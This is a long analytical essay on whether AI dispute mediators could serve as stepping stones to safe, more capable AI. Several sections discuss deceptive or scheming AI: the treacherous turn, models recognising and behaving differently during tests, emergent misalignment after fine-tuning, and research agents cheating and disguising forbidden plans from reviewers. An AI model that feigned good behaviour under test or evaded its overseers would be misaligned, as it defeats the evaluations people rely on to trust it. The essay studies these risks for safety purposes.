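Many disputes don't require this much understanding. A refund claim may depend only on whether a parcel arrived, and Adjusted Winner can divide a couple's furniture without information about what each item is. A program that follows a fixed rule and receives no feedback from its ratings can't learn to exploit them. Some safe dispute-settlers already exist, so the tension between safety and competence is no reason to doubt that they are possible.

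But people have to do a lot of the work before such a program can start. Somebody decides that the only question is whether the parcel arrived, and Ann and Ben decide what belongs on the list. The program is safe largely because it leaves out the part of mediation that requires understanding people. A mediator that helps Ben realise what he wants needs that understanding. The best compromise may be a system that knows a great deal but can do very little, with no memory of past cases, no way to contact people who haven't asked for help, and a person who can stop it. This depends on those limits working, and the system's broad knowledge would make it better at getting around them.

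### Whether quiet is the right goal

Besides getting a good score without making peace, a system might make peace when it shouldn't. Stray distinguishes *resolving* a conflict, which means ending it, from *transforming* it, which means changing the relationship or the conditions that caused it. He quotes the peacebuilder John Paul Lederach on people who distrusted conflict resolution because they saw it as a way to get rid of a conflict while others were raising legitimate issues. In their experience, quick solutions to deep problems usually produced good words but no real change.

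Suppose the boiler fails in a building with 20 flats, and a new boiler would cost the landlord £10,000. Each tenant complains separately. A mediator gets each of them to accept £200 and drop the complaint, because no tenant alone could force the landlord to replace the boiler. The landlord pays £4,000, the mediator records 20 settlements, and the building still has no heating. If the tenants had known about one another's complaints, they might have gone to court together and got a new boiler.

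All four repairs to the reward could miss this. The tenants brought the disputes themselves and agreed to the terms, and after six months they may still think £200 was better than nothing. A cap wouldn't help, because the mediator didn't inflate the number of disputes. The settlements also count as peaceful in the sense of the necessity claim, because nobody used force, threats or deception.

The mediator could tell the tenants about one another, but doing so might break a promise of confidentiality, and landlords would probably stop using it. If it went further and refused to settle complaints that it considered just, it would be acting as a judge. A more modest safeguard is for the mediator to tell each tenant, before recording a settlement, what a court would probably order and whether tenants can bring a joint claim. It can do this without deciding who is right.

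Measuring hostility instead of counting settlements has a similar weakness. Stray discusses an index that rates politicians' language on a scale from 1 to 8, and reports that AI models can apply it almost as consistently as people. But a tenant who has been cold for a month may well write an angry letter, and a system that rewards a calm tone would count that against the tenant. Stray's list of good and bad conflict includes Martin Luther King's distinction between creative and violent tension. A friendly AI would need to reduce violent tension without suppressing creative tension, and a low number of complaints could result from reducing the first or suppressing the second.

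Even a fair mediator might do harm if people relied on it too much. In a 2026 article for the University of Notre Dame's Kroc Institute, Lena Slachmuijlder, an adviser on digital peacebuilding, argues that AI systems weaken people's ability to handle conflict because they are too easy to get along with. They have no needs of their own, they don't interrupt, and they never ask the user to change. People used to this may get out of practice at negotiating, setting boundaries and living with disagreement.

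The experiment by Cheng and colleagues supports part of this argument, since a single flattering conversation made people less willing to repair a relationship. But it measured their intentions right afterwards, not their skill after years of using AI. It also compared two AI models, so it is better evidence against flattery than against AI advice. The flattering model mentioned the other person and their perspective less often, and its designers could change that.

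Slachmuijlder also wants people to keep using AI for conflicts. She recommends systems that point out disagreements and challenge users, and tools such as Discurso.ai, which lets people practise negotiating and gives them feedback. She also favours Stray's idea of "maximum equal approval", which judges a system by whether people on opposing sides agree that it represented their views fairly, even if they still disagree with each other. This would remove the incentive to force an agreement, but because it still depends on approval, a system could do well by describing each side's views in a flattering way.

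Whether a mediator weakens people's skills depends on what they would have done without it. Two neighbours who would otherwise have stopped speaking lose no practice by using one, and they may learn something from watching it work. A couple who used to settle most of their quarrels themselves might lose a lot of practice. They would also bring the system more genuine disputes, which would raise its score even though it had provoked none of them. Teaching them to settle their own quarrels would lower its score.

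## What success on small disputes shows about a more capable system

Suppose the builders follow the commenter's advice, and their limited mediator spends a year settling quarrels over fences, deposits and pianos. Most people are happy with the results, and nobody finds a threat or a lie in its messages. According to the evidence claim, this record is a reason to trust a more capable system. The strength of that reason depends on how often a system that would later prove dangerous would have built up the same record.

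### What a pass is worth

If a friendly AI must be able to settle small disputes, then a system that can't settle them isn't friendly. Success is weaker evidence and doesn't prove that a system is friendly, because an unfriendly system may have the same skill.

In a hypothetical group of 200 candidate systems, half would be safe if their builders made them much more capable, and half wouldn't. Each takes a test in settling small disputes, which 95% of the safe systems and 80% of the unsafe ones pass. The safe systems that fail do so through bad luck, such as being assigned two neighbours who hate each other. Most of the unsafe ones pass because a competent system can usually settle a quarrel about a fence, even if it would be unsafe with more power.

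| Result | Safe systems | Unsafe systems | Chance that a system with this result is safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | 95 | 80 | 54% |
| Fail | 5 | 20 | 20% |

Before the test, any given system has a 50% chance of being safe. A pass raises that chance by about four percentage points, and a failure lowers it by 30 points. The pass rates are only illustrative, but a pass will always be weak evidence of safety if dangerous systems pass almost as often as safe ones.

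If the results were independent, ten passes in a row would raise the chance to about 85%. But a system that is dangerous only because it would abuse great power will settle the tenth fence dispute as easily as the first, so its later passes add almost no evidence.

A test is much more useful if dangerous systems find it harder to pass. If only 20% of the unsafe systems passed, a single pass would raise the chance that the system is safe from 50% to about 83%. Builders should therefore choose disputes where the system could gain by behaving badly. For example, they could reward it for speed and give it a case in which pressuring Ann is quicker than finding her a fair deal.

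### Three hundred clean trials

We can also use a long record to estimate an upper limit on the mediator's failure rate. Suppose it handles 300 disputes without a failure. If its true failure rate were 1%, the chance of such a record would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%, so the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is about 1%. When there are no failures, dividing 3 by the number of disputes gives approximately this limit.

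A failure rate of 1% would still mean 10,000 failures in a million disputes. To lower the upper limit on the failure rate to one in 10,000, the builders would need about 30,000 trials without a failure.

The limit also applies only to new cases from the same source as the trials. If all 300 disputes were between neighbours in Leeds, it covers other disputes between neighbours in Leeds, but not a custody battle or a border conflict. The trials must be independent too. If the builders wrote ten disputes and ran 30 versions of each, they may have closer to ten trials, for which the upper limit is 26%. Somebody also has to recognise the failures, which is hard if the mediator has changed what Ben wants.

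Trials are especially likely to miss harmful behavior when opportunities for it are rare. If one dispute in a thousand gave the mediator an opportunity to do serious harm, and it did so every time, it would still have a 74% chance of completing 300 trials without doing any.

Even a very long record of small disputes leaves three gaps:

- **From able to willing.** The mediator can find fair deals, but it might not do so when it would gain more from an unfair one. Language models that could suggest sensible trades might still refuse every concession as parties, as the models in Payne's nuclear games did.
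- **From low stakes to high.** A system may behave well over a fence because there is nothing much to gain by behaving badly.
- **From this system to its successor.** The system that people eventually want to trust will usually be a different one.

### Good behaviour as a strategy

The most worrying way the first two gaps could matter is what the philosopher Nick Bostrom called the *treacherous turn* in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. An AI cooperates while it is weak, because people would otherwise correct it or switch it off. It stops once it is strong enough to get what it wants without their cooperation.

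Danaher, in *Why AI Doomsayers are like Sceptical Theists and Why it Matters*, describes Bostrom's argument that an unfriendly AI would behave well in a closed test environment in order to be released. If so, repeated good behaviour there would not show that a new system is safe to release, although such testing is a natural response to worries about dangerous AI. Bostrom argues that the AI would show its real goals only when it is "strong enough that human opposition is ineffectual". It might also deliberately fail some of the harder tests so that people underestimate it.

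Passing tests can raise confidence that a system is safe only up to a point. Suppose that out of 100 systems, 50 are safe, 30 are unsafe and will eventually fail a test, and 20 are unsafe but behave perfectly whenever they are tested. Enough tests will expose the 30 but never the 20, so even after a million clean trials, the chance that a system is safe is only 50 in 70, or about 71%.

Danaher worries that this argument proves too much. He compares Bostrom to sceptical theists, religious thinkers who say that suffering which looks pointless may serve a purpose humans can't grasp. Both argue that we understand a superior mind too poorly to infer how things are from how they look. But if an AI can hide its abilities, one may already be doing so. Danaher's examples are Google's self-driving car and IBM's Watson, a program that won a quiz show, which might be hiding their abilities until we let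 them onto the roads or into hospitals.

Danaher sees two possible responses to this conclusion. One is to call it absurd, revise the idea of the treacherous turn, and carry on with cautious testing. The other is to accept it and be much more worried than Bostrom, to the point of shutting down AI research. Danaher concludes that people in this debate need to reconsider how much weight a merely possible scenario deserves.

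Clean trials can be strong evidence of safety even if some systems are perfect pretenders, which are unsafe but pass every trial. If only one system in 100 were a perfect pretender, and half were safe, enough clean trials would raise the chance that a system is safe from 50% to 50 in 51, or about 98%. The strength of this evidence depends on how common perfect pretenders are, which the trials can't show. Builders would need other evidence for that, such as an examination of the system's internal workings or a demonstration that it is too weak to plan such a deception.

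### Too weak to pretend

A limited system can sometimes provide that second kind of evidence. A program that divides furniture with Adjusted Winner makes no long-term plans and can't detect that it is being tested, so it can't be behaving well now in order to act differently later. The same is true of the commenter's preliminary program.

If a limited system is too weak to do anything bad, its good conduct is poor evidence about how a stronger system would behave. Suppose 100 of 200 candidate systems are safe and 100 are unsafe. If all of them are too weak to do anything bad, all 200 pass the test, so the chance that a system that passes is safe is still 50%.

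A treacherous turn can also happen without any pretending. Bostrom imagined an AI with the goal of making its sponsor happy. At first it can only do this by being useful and pleasant. Later, with the same goal, it becomes clever enough to realise that electrodes in the sponsor's brain would work better.

The commenter's mediator could change its behavior in the same way. While it is bad at persuasion, finding two people a fair deal may be the easiest way to earn its reward, but if it becomes very good at persuasion, changing what they want may be easier. Its early fair deals would be genuine, but anyone who relied on them to predict its later behavior would be wrong.

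The most informative system to test would therefore be one of intermediate ability, able to see that deception would help it but not yet good at deceiving. Bostrom called the moment when an AI first sees this the "conception of deception", and thought the AI might quickly hide that it had happened. Children usually get caught a few times when they first learn to lie, but a language model may be harder to catch because it has read thousands of accounts of how liars get caught. Builders would have a better chance of noticing the change if they tested the mediator again after every increase in ability, instead of relying on a test of the weakest version.

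### Models that recognise tests

To behave well only during tests, a system has to recognize when it is being tested. Current language models can do this to some extent. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) reports a comparison of two Anthropic models by the UK's AI Security Institute. When the testers asked afterwards, Claude Opus 4.5 identified the situation as an evaluation 12.5% of the time, and its successor, Claude Opus 4.6, did so 45.5% of the time. But the newer model mentioned this without being asked only 2.3% of the time, compared with 11.0% for the older one. Judging by unprompted remarks alone would have made the newer model seem less aware of tests, although it was better at recognizing them.

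Some of this recognition can be detected in the models' internal activity. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports results from probes, which are simple classifiers trained on that activity, for six models. In all six, probes could distinguish test prompts from the kind ordinary users send. Given one random prompt of each kind, the best probe for each model would correctly pick out the test prompt more than 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The probes are far from perfect, and a model's internal activity may differ between the two kinds of prompt without affecting its behavior.

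There is some evidence that models act differently when they think they are being tested. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* cites an experiment in which researchers added thoughts about being tested to a model's written reasoning, or removed them, and this changed how often the model took covert actions. It also cites a finding that models that mention a test often behave more safely. If so, safety tests will tend to make models look safer than they are.

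The jersey dispute in Hale and Gratch's experiment would be easy to recognise as a test, because the jersey did not exist. Builders can avoid this problem by testing a mediator on real small disputes. Two neighbours arguing about a fence give it no clue that it is being tested, and if it treats them badly, the harm is limited and probably reversible. Nobody could responsibly run such a test in a real nuclear crisis. This is a good argument for starting with small disputes, but it doesn't help with a system that behaves well only when the stakes are low, whether or not it suspects a test.

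### Small changes with broad effects

The third gap, from one system to its successor, would exist even if no AI tried to deceive anyone. A successor may be a new model or the old one after further training. Developers often *fine-tune* a finished model (train it a little more on a smaller set of examples), which can change its behaviour far beyond those examples.

In the best-known case, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks with insecure solutions. Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), a press release about their paper in *Nature*, reports that the fine-tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time, but also gave harmful or hostile answers to about 20% of a set of questions unrelated to code, compared with 0% for the original. When asked for its philosophical thoughts, for example, it suggested that AI should enslave humans. Betley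 and colleagues called this *emergent misalignment*. Even if the original model had mediated disputes without fault for a year, that record would not have shown how the fine-tuned model would behave.

The effect also appears outside code. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4o on bad advice in eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance. All the resulting models became broadly misaligned. One fine-tuned only on bad advice about cars suggested robbing a bank when asked for a quick way to make money. Subtly wrong advice caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong advice, which makes the problem harder to spot by reading the training examples.

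Wang and colleagues got a similar result with reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from a score instead of example answers. Reinforcement learning is closer to the commenter's design. If the score rewarded bad mediation, the damage might spread to the system's other behaviour, though perhaps not to all of it. Wang and colleagues found more deception and sabotage of oversight, but no broad misalignment, in models that had learned to cheat on real coding tasks.

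Researchers still disagree about the cause. One explanation is that language models learn to imitate many kinds of characters from their training text, and bad examples lead them to imitate a bad one. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found internal features linked to sarcasm, manipulation and similar traits in four models. Strengthening a single feature made a well-behaved model misaligned in up to 62% of its answers, and weakening such features made misaligned models behave almost normally again. When they searched a million web pages for text related to these features, they repeatedly found stories about villains.

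*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) describes a small set of internal directions that already exist in a model before fine-tuning. Blocking these directions throughout fine-tuning reduced the rate of misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero. The paper also cites a control from the original work, in which presenting the same insecure code as material for a security course removed most of the broad misalignment. A mediator might similarly learn different lessons from a transcript of a manipulative negotiation, depending on whether its builders present the transcript as an example to copy or as a warning.

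This explanation partly supports the evidence claim. If one character shapes a model's behaviour in many areas, dishonesty in small disputes would suggest trouble elsewhere, and honesty would be mildly reassuring. We would learn much less from testing one skill if each had its own character.

Success on small disputes is only loosely connected to how a more capable system would behave. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found that misalignment after narrow fine-tuning is broad but uneven, so a model may answer some questions well and others badly. They also found that a model's internal activity before fine-tuning could help predict which answers would get worse. Such predictions might one day give builders some warning about a successor.

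In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) measured the unevenness across eight models and 13 sets of training data. They scored eight kinds of bad behaviour separately, including deception, discrimination and flattery, on 3,202 test items. Models with almost the same overall rate of misalignment could behave badly in very different ways. A mediator that never deceives anyone might therefore still discriminate against some people, and testing it only for deception would miss this.

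Domingues and colleagues also warn that published rates depend heavily on the questions, the AI model that judges the answers, and where researchers draw the line between acceptable and misaligned. The 20% figure is therefore not a general measure of how much damage fine-tuning does. They cite work showing that after some attempted fixes, models pass standard tests but still misbehave when a particular context triggers it. A mediator's 300 trials might not have included such a context.

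### When good behaviour carries over

Good behaviour can spread from narrow training too. In *Emergent alignment and the projectability of ethical personas*, Del Pinal, Lee and colleagues (2026) took a small model, Mistral 7B, which they had trained to be helpful but not to refuse harmful requests, and fine-tuned copies of it on 1,000 examples each. Half were ordinary helpful answers. The other half were good responses to harmful requests of a single kind, either to help harass somebody or to help break the law.

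Del Pinal and colleagues removed overlapping examples to make sure that any improvement came from a different area. For instance, the harassment set contained nothing that also involved weapons. The fine-tuned models still did significantly better than the original on a general safety test and on the kinds of requests that had been filtered out.

They repeated this with four sets of written principles. Three came from well-known ethical theories, which judge actions by consequences, duties or virtues, and the fourth told the AI to defer to humans. Narrow training helped with all four. But the principles that worked best when training covered every area did not always carry over best from a single area. Builders who choose a mediator's principles by how well it settles fence disputes might therefore choose the wrong ones for a more general system.

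Wang and colleagues also found that about 200 harmless examples were enough to remove the misalignment caused by training on insecure code. Models they fine-tuned on good advice did not become misaligned, so training a mediator on honest, careful settlements is unlikely to do harm and might improve its behavior elsewhere.

These are the most encouraging results for the evidence claim, but they fall far short of establishing it. Del Pinal and colleagues began with a model that had no safety training, so it had plenty of room to improve. Their models may also have learned mainly to refuse, which helps with requests about both harassment and weapons but is of little use to a mediator. Both studies measured how behaviour spreads from one subject to another within the same model, not whether it carries over to a more capable one. Further training on a similar number of examples might also undo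 a repair that took 200.

### The Shepherd Test

A mediator in a small dispute has little power over Ann and Ben, who can ignore its messages or complain about it. A much more capable AI might have a great deal of power over them. Bouneffouf, Riemer and Varshney (2025), in *The Ultimate Test of Superintelligent AI Agents*, propose examining how an AI treats weaker agents. They call this the *Shepherd Test*, because a shepherd cares for a flock, protects it and sometimes kills some of the animals.

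The main example is a household robot that shares a home with three simpler machines: a cleaning robot that gets stuck, a toy robot that often breaks down and a simulated pet that needs recharging. The main robot earns a reward only for keeping the home clean, safe and efficient. Nobody tells it how to treat the others. Observers see whether it guides the pet to its charger, shuts the pet out of rooms for no reason or lets the toy stay broken because repairing it would waste time. They also ask the robot to justify what it did.

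This test addresses what an AI would do with power over others more directly than a fence dispute does, but its pass mark is odd. Bouneffouf and colleagues score the robot from 0 to 1 on using weaker agents, controlling them, caring for them and preserving itself. To pass, it needs scores well above 0.5 for use, control and self-preservation, but only a limited amount of care. A robot that exploited the toy, confined the pet and guarded its own battery could therefore pass if it sometimes showed care. The formula also leaves out the robot's ability to justify itself, which they describe as crucial.

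That makes sense if passing is a warning, and Bouneffouf and colleagues do say that an AI with these abilities has crossed a potentially dangerous threshold of intelligence. But they also suggest that "Shepherd-compliant certification" could set standards for how AI agents should behave, and an AI should not be certified for exploiting others. Their proposal is conceptual, and they report no experiments.

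Builders could keep the set-up and reverse the scoring, so that an AI passes by caring for weaker agents and controlling them no more than necessary. They could also turn it into a small dispute. For example, the cleaning robot and the pet might both need the only charger while the main robot's own battery is running low. The main robot would then have to settle a dispute in which it is the strongest party, has something to lose and would face no complaints if it took the charger. Passing this test would be better evidence than settling a quarrel about somebody else's fence, because a selfish system would find it harder to pass.

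Success on small disputes would not be very good evidence of how a more capable system would behave. A system that recognised it was being tested would look after a pet for as long as anyone was watching. A robot that leaves a toy uncharged to clean the floor may have correctly judged that the toy doesn't mind, in which case its treatment of toys is a poor guide to how it would treat people.

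## Using each limited system to build the next

A mediator's good record is weak evidence about a more capable system, but builders could still use the mediator to make that system safer. They might get four things from it:

- methods that worked, such as a way of asking for consent that doesn't put pressure on people
- examples of failures, which they can turn into tests for its successor
- checking tools, such as a program that flags threatening messages
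- labour, if the mediator can do some of the work of building or testing its successor

A system must be fairly capable to do useful work on the next one, and its builders must then trust that work, but they can learn from its failures without trusting it. After cybersecurity incidents involving its models in 2026, Anthropic acknowledged that its pre-release audits had not warned of misalignment this severe. It has since added tests for the same behaviour, including a hacking exercise that can't be solved by attacking only the permitted targets. Likewise, if a mediator wore Ann down with 40 messages, its builders could test every later mediator for the same behaviour.

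### Scaffolding made of proofs

In *The Safe-AI Scaffolding Strategy is a positive way forward*, Omohundro (2013) proposed that developers build a series of limited systems, proving each one safe before using it to build a more powerful and less limited one. He compared this to building a stone arch, which is unstable until it is finished, so ancient builders laid the stones over a wooden frame and removed the frame at the end. The early systems would model human values and forms of government, and construct the safety proofs for their successors.

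A dispute-settler could help with the modelling, since each settlement records what two people were willing to exchange. It would not help with the proofs, which the strategy depends on because a proof covers every case its specification describes, whereas 300 trials without a failure only put a limit on the failure rate in similar cases.

*Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) explains how people could get such proofs from an AI they don't trust. The method relies on *proof-carrying code*, software that comes with a mathematical proof that it meets a specification.

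1. People write the specification, with help from AI.
2. An AI writes a program and a proof that the program meets the specification.
3. A simple checker verifies the proof.
4. The hardware refuses to run any program that fails this check.

The AI may be dishonest, but it can't prove something false, however intelligent it is. Finding a proof can take an enormous search, while checking one is easy. One checker for MetaMath, a formal language for mathematics, is only 300 lines long.

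For example, builders may want a mediator that never writes to anybody who hasn't asked for help. They can state this precisely by requiring the address on every outgoing message to be on a list of people who signed up. An AI could then write the messaging program and prove that it obeys the rule. A rule against pressuring Ann would be much harder to use, because nobody knows how to define pressure as a mathematical property of a message.

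Tegmark and Omohundro also expect that the verified systems will generally not be neural networks, because the inner workings of language models look far too messy to verify easily. They would use neural networks to discover knowledge and then turn that knowledge into ordinary code. For a mediator, this would mean turning the way a language model can tell that Ben is about to walk out into code.

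By 2026, proofs about ordinary software had become fairly practical. *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (2026), a thesis on using language models to find such proofs, notes that provably correct software is already used in cryptography, compilers and operating system kernels, though it remains rare elsewhere.

AI is making such software easier to write. In *A benchmark for vericoding*, Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025) gave language models formal specifications and asked for programs with proofs. The models succeeded on 82% of the tasks in the programming language Dafny, 44% in Verus and 27% in Lean. On the easier task of verifying existing Dafny programs, the success rate rose from 68% to 96% in a year. But when Bursuc and colleagues inspected a sample of their specifications, they found a handful that a trivial program could satisfy, because a translation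 had lost something or the person who wrote the specification had left something out. A valid proof that a program meets such a specification doesn't show that the program does what was intended.

Proofs about neural networks are much further behind. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) still call this an open problem in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. In one kind of task, a tool must prove that small changes to an image can't change how a network classifies it. A tool earns 10 points for a correct answer and loses 150 for a wrong one. Even so, the verdict in a borderline case can depend on how the computer rounds numbers. Proving that a mediator is fair would be far harder than proving that a network still recognises a slightly blurred 7.

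Verification may also have a limit that better tools can't remove. According to *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026), any sound verification system of a very general kind is limited in what it can certify, because some cases contain more information than the system can describe, and extra computing power doesn't help. Builders could keep each successor simple enough to verify, though this might also keep it from being very capable.

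*AI Security Priorities* (2026) recommends proofs about the infrastructure around an AI, such as a proof that an agent can operate only within approved systems, but says this cannot eliminate all risks. With current methods, Omohundro's builders might therefore be able to prove whom a mediator can contact and which files it can read, but not that its advice is good.

### Friendly enough to help

A proposal on LessWrong starts without proofs. The builders first make an AI that isn't friendly but is friendly enough to help them design one that is. It searches for plans, predicts the result of each, and shows that result to simulations of several trusted people, any of whom can veto the plan. If the builders ask for a friendly AI, it helps them work out what they mean, build it and prove that it is safe. The proposer granted that the first AI would also exterminate humanity if the builders asked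 for that and meant it. It was also supposed to buy time by sabotaging other people's dangerous AI projects, which is not a peaceful way to settle disputes.

As in *The Friendly AI Game*, a bad plan might manipulate the simulated overseers. A commenter also suspected that, as problems get harder, bad plans would multiply faster than the rules that block them. In the commenter's made-up example, the cheapest good plan for a simple problem costs 12 and three bad plans cost 11, so the builders can block those with three rules. For a hard problem, the cheapest good plan costs 8,000 and a thousand bad plans cost between 7,996 and 7,999. The rules from easier problems block 300 of these, leaving 700 that need new rules.

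The proposer replied that the builders don't need to block every bad plan, because the simulated people will veto most of them. The risk depends on how many bad plans these people have to judge before they reach a good one. If each bad plan has a 1 in 1,000 chance of fooling them, the chance that at least one gets through is 0.3% with three bad plans and about 50% with 700. The proposer hoped that the AI could learn rules of thumb that remove most bad plans automatically. If these removed 90% of the 700, the chance would fall to about 7%, which is still far too high if the bad plan is a catastrophe.

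The proposer admitted that only experiments could show how these numbers grow, and a limited mediator would be a cheap way to run one. Its builders could count how many new rules they need as they move from disputes over fences to deposits to custody. If the count rises steeply, they have good reason to stop before building anything more capable.

### Ten handovers

Even a small risk at each handover from one system to the next adds up. If each handover is sound with probability *r*, then all *n* handovers are sound with probability *r*ⁿ, provided that failures are independent and nobody corrects them. If each handover is 95% reliable, the chance that all of them are sound is about 77% for five handovers and about 60% for ten. Raising the chance for ten to 95% would require each handover to be about 99.5% reliable.

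Reliability may also fall with each handover, since more capable systems are harder to check. If it started at 95% and dropped by two percentage points each time, all five handovers would succeed only about 62% of the time.

Checking can help a great deal. If 5% of handovers are flawed, and a checker catches 80% of those and the builders repair every one it catches, only 1% of handovers remain flawed, and ten in a row succeed about 90% of the time. A second checker adds less if it misses the same flaws as the first.

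| Who checks each handover | Handovers that remain flawed | Chance that ten in a row are sound |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 5% | 60% |
| One checker that catches 80% of flaws | 1% | 90% |
| Two such checkers with unrelated blind spots | 0.2% | 98% |
| Two such checkers with the same blind spots | 1% | 90% |
| One checker that can't see half of the flaws and catches 80% of the rest | 3% | 74% |

The last row shows what can happen when a checker shares flaws with the system it checks. If both learned from text in which politeness counts as respect, both may fail to detect polite messages that put pressure on Ann. A proof checker avoids this problem because it doesn't share the flaws of the AI that wrote the proof, but it can't catch a mistake in the specification.

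In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) analyse a chain in which each AI agent helps produce the evidence that the next one is not scheming (covertly pursuing a hidden objective). They argue that the chain can fail even if no agent tries to sabotage it. Much safety research depends on judgements that are hard to check, such as whether an honesty test predicts real-world behaviour well. Human reviewers make systematic mistakes in these judgements, and an AI that learns from their approval will tend to make the mistakes they don't notice.

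It may also make mistakes that nobody thinks to look for. Bowkis and colleagues imagine an agent that names a test file "scheming_test.py", which reveals the test's purpose to the model being tested.

They are particularly concerned about evidence that only looks independent. Suppose ten papers each conclude that the next agent is safe, and each has a 20% chance of being wrong. If their errors were independent, the chance that all ten are wrong would be about one in ten million. But if all ten rely on the same assumption, which has a 20% chance of being false and would make them all wrong if it were, that chance is 20%. Agents that share their training are likely to share assumptions.

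Physicists recover from their mistakes because later experiments expose them, but a developer who releases a dangerous AI by mistake may not get a second chance. Developers who start with systems for small disputes can correct many mistakes with little harm done. They can no longer count on this once they use one of these systems to build another that could do serious damage.

### Claude as a safety researcher

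AI systems already do some of this work. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, a study Anthropic released in August 2026, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had Claude Opus 4.8 look for ways to correct ten kinds of bad behaviour in smaller models, including deception and flattery. For each kind, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent would search the literature, propose a training method, train the smaller model for about half an hour and send it to a separate evaluator. The agents could see one another's results and build on them. They were not allowed to copy behaviour from a stronger model or use test data, and a method that significantly damaged the model's general abilities didn't count.

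According to Anthropic, the agents closed between 26% and 96% of the gap between the original model's score and a perfect one. Their methods also helped on tests the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times as large. When they trained against only one test, the improvement did not generalise.

On deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap, compared with an average of 20% for methods from six experienced human researchers. The comparison somewhat favors the agents, because the humans had up to eight hours and couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results, while the agents' figure is for the best of roughly 150 attempts.

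A second experiment was closer to Omohundro's strategy because a weaker model, Claude Sonnet 5, created training data for a stronger one, an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 solutions, and the best one closed 65% of the safety gap with about 2,400 examples. The released version of Opus 4.8, after Anthropic's full safety training, closed 72% of it. But the two models were almost equally capable (156 and 158 on a general index), and the early version had already received some safety-related training. The result is therefore weak evidence about a larger jump in capability.

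Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. Most often, an agent resubmitted the same model in the hope of a luckier score. Some agents tried to disguise a forbidden plan from the reviewer. Claude Opus 4.8 both confirmed the cheating and did the research in the main experiments, so the true rate could be higher if it has blind spots about its own behaviour. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that most of the cheating was caught, because the model's intentions still tend to appear in its written reasoning, but warns that this might not be true of future models.

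The method also needs a way to measure the failure. Public tests for flattery exist, but a mediator that gradually changed what Ben wants might pass them all, and the agents would then have no score to improve. Chen and colleagues say that unknown and rare failures remain a problem, and they did not test whether the improvements survive extensive further training. Their agents do the work that Omohundro's strategy calls for, but they rely on test scores instead of proofs.

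### Limiting the task or the mandate

Builders could also avoid creating a single general system. *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) describes a large collection of specialised AI services that together could do everything a general AI could, including developing new services. In mediation, one service might summarise each side's account, another might value the house, and others might draft options or look for threats in messages.

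This approach might ease two difficulties with the LessWrong design. A mediator needs to know a lot about people, but Drexler argues that a system with broad knowledge can still have a narrow task, as a translation service does. He also distinguishes advice that would work well if people followed it from advice designed to make them follow it. A service could score each option by how well it would work for Ann and Ben if they chose it, and leave the choice to them, whereas the LessWrong system earns a reward when people accept. Competition might still favour manipulative services, for example if customers choose the mediator with the highest settlement rate.

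Drexler's *MDL Intelligence Distillation* (2015) had earlier proposed a stricter method in case AI learns to improve itself before anyone can control it. Developers would shrink the AI to the smallest program that can still learn, which should remove most of its knowledge and any plans it has. They would then teach each copy of it one specialised subject, and could use these specialists to work on controlling superintelligence. This might produce an excellent aircraft designer that knows nothing about politics. The method is less promising for mediators, because it can be extremely hard to judge what a system could infer from everyday knowledge about people.

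Drexler also warned that safe components can form a risky system. A service that drafts persuasive messages and a service that measures which messages people accept could each be harmless alone but become manipulative when combined. Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* describes a study in which teams of AI agents produced more effective but less aligned solutions than individual agents did.

*A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future* proposes limiting the system's mandate instead. The term "night watchman" comes from the philosopher Robert Nozick's idea of a minimal state that only protects people from violence and theft. A coalition that might include the United States and China would build an artificial superintelligence (ASI) to keep the peace while humanity decides what to do next. It would prevent invasions, large biological attacks and the creation of dangerous rivals.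 National governments would still handle small disputes, so this plan starts with the conflicts that the LessWrong commenter would have left until last.

If Russia prepared to invade Poland, the night watchman would warn that the invasion would fail. If Russia went ahead, the watchman would destroy the Russian weapons without injuring anyone. This might save many lives, but it relies on a threat of force, so it isn't peaceful settlement. It would also change the disagreement point in international negotiations. One commenter observed that if war is no longer the last resort, what replaces it matters a great deal, and a country that expects to lose from the change may oppose the whole plan. Another suspected that an AI trained for this role would also pick up other values and so could not be neutral.

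The proposal assumes that developers already know how to align a superintelligence, so it can't help them learn how. But a limited mediator might help with the proposal, because the major powers would first have to agree on the mandate, including what the night watchman should do about Taiwan, and would later need a way to settle arguments over what the mandate means.

### Whether small steps can solve a philosophical problem

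Some critics think that making a superintelligence safe is mainly a philosophical problem, which gradual improvements to the controls on weaker systems won't solve. Engineers can keep improving an autopilot because they know what a good flight is, but it is much less clear what a superintelligence should aim for. An AI could also be very good at technical work and poor at philosophy, in which case it would speed up the development of powerful AI more than the search for a way to make such AI safe.

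A defender of gradual work replied that if humans can solve the problem, slightly more capable AI systems can solve it too, and much faster. If 50 people would need 50 years, 50 equally able systems working 1,200 times as fast would need about 15 days. These systems could handle small, checkable tasks, such as finding the proof of a lemma. They could also predict how useful a researcher will find each of ten papers. The researcher would then read one paper at random and score the prediction for it, which gives the system an incentive to make all ten predictions as accurate as it can.

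The critic answered that this leaves humans to do the philosophy at human speed. An AI that could predict people's considered philosophical judgements might do more, but by then it would probably be dangerously capable in other areas. The defender suggested splitting the work into many small parts and having AI systems check one another, with people making random checks. That would reduce the human workload, though systems with the same blind spots could still approve one another's mistakes.

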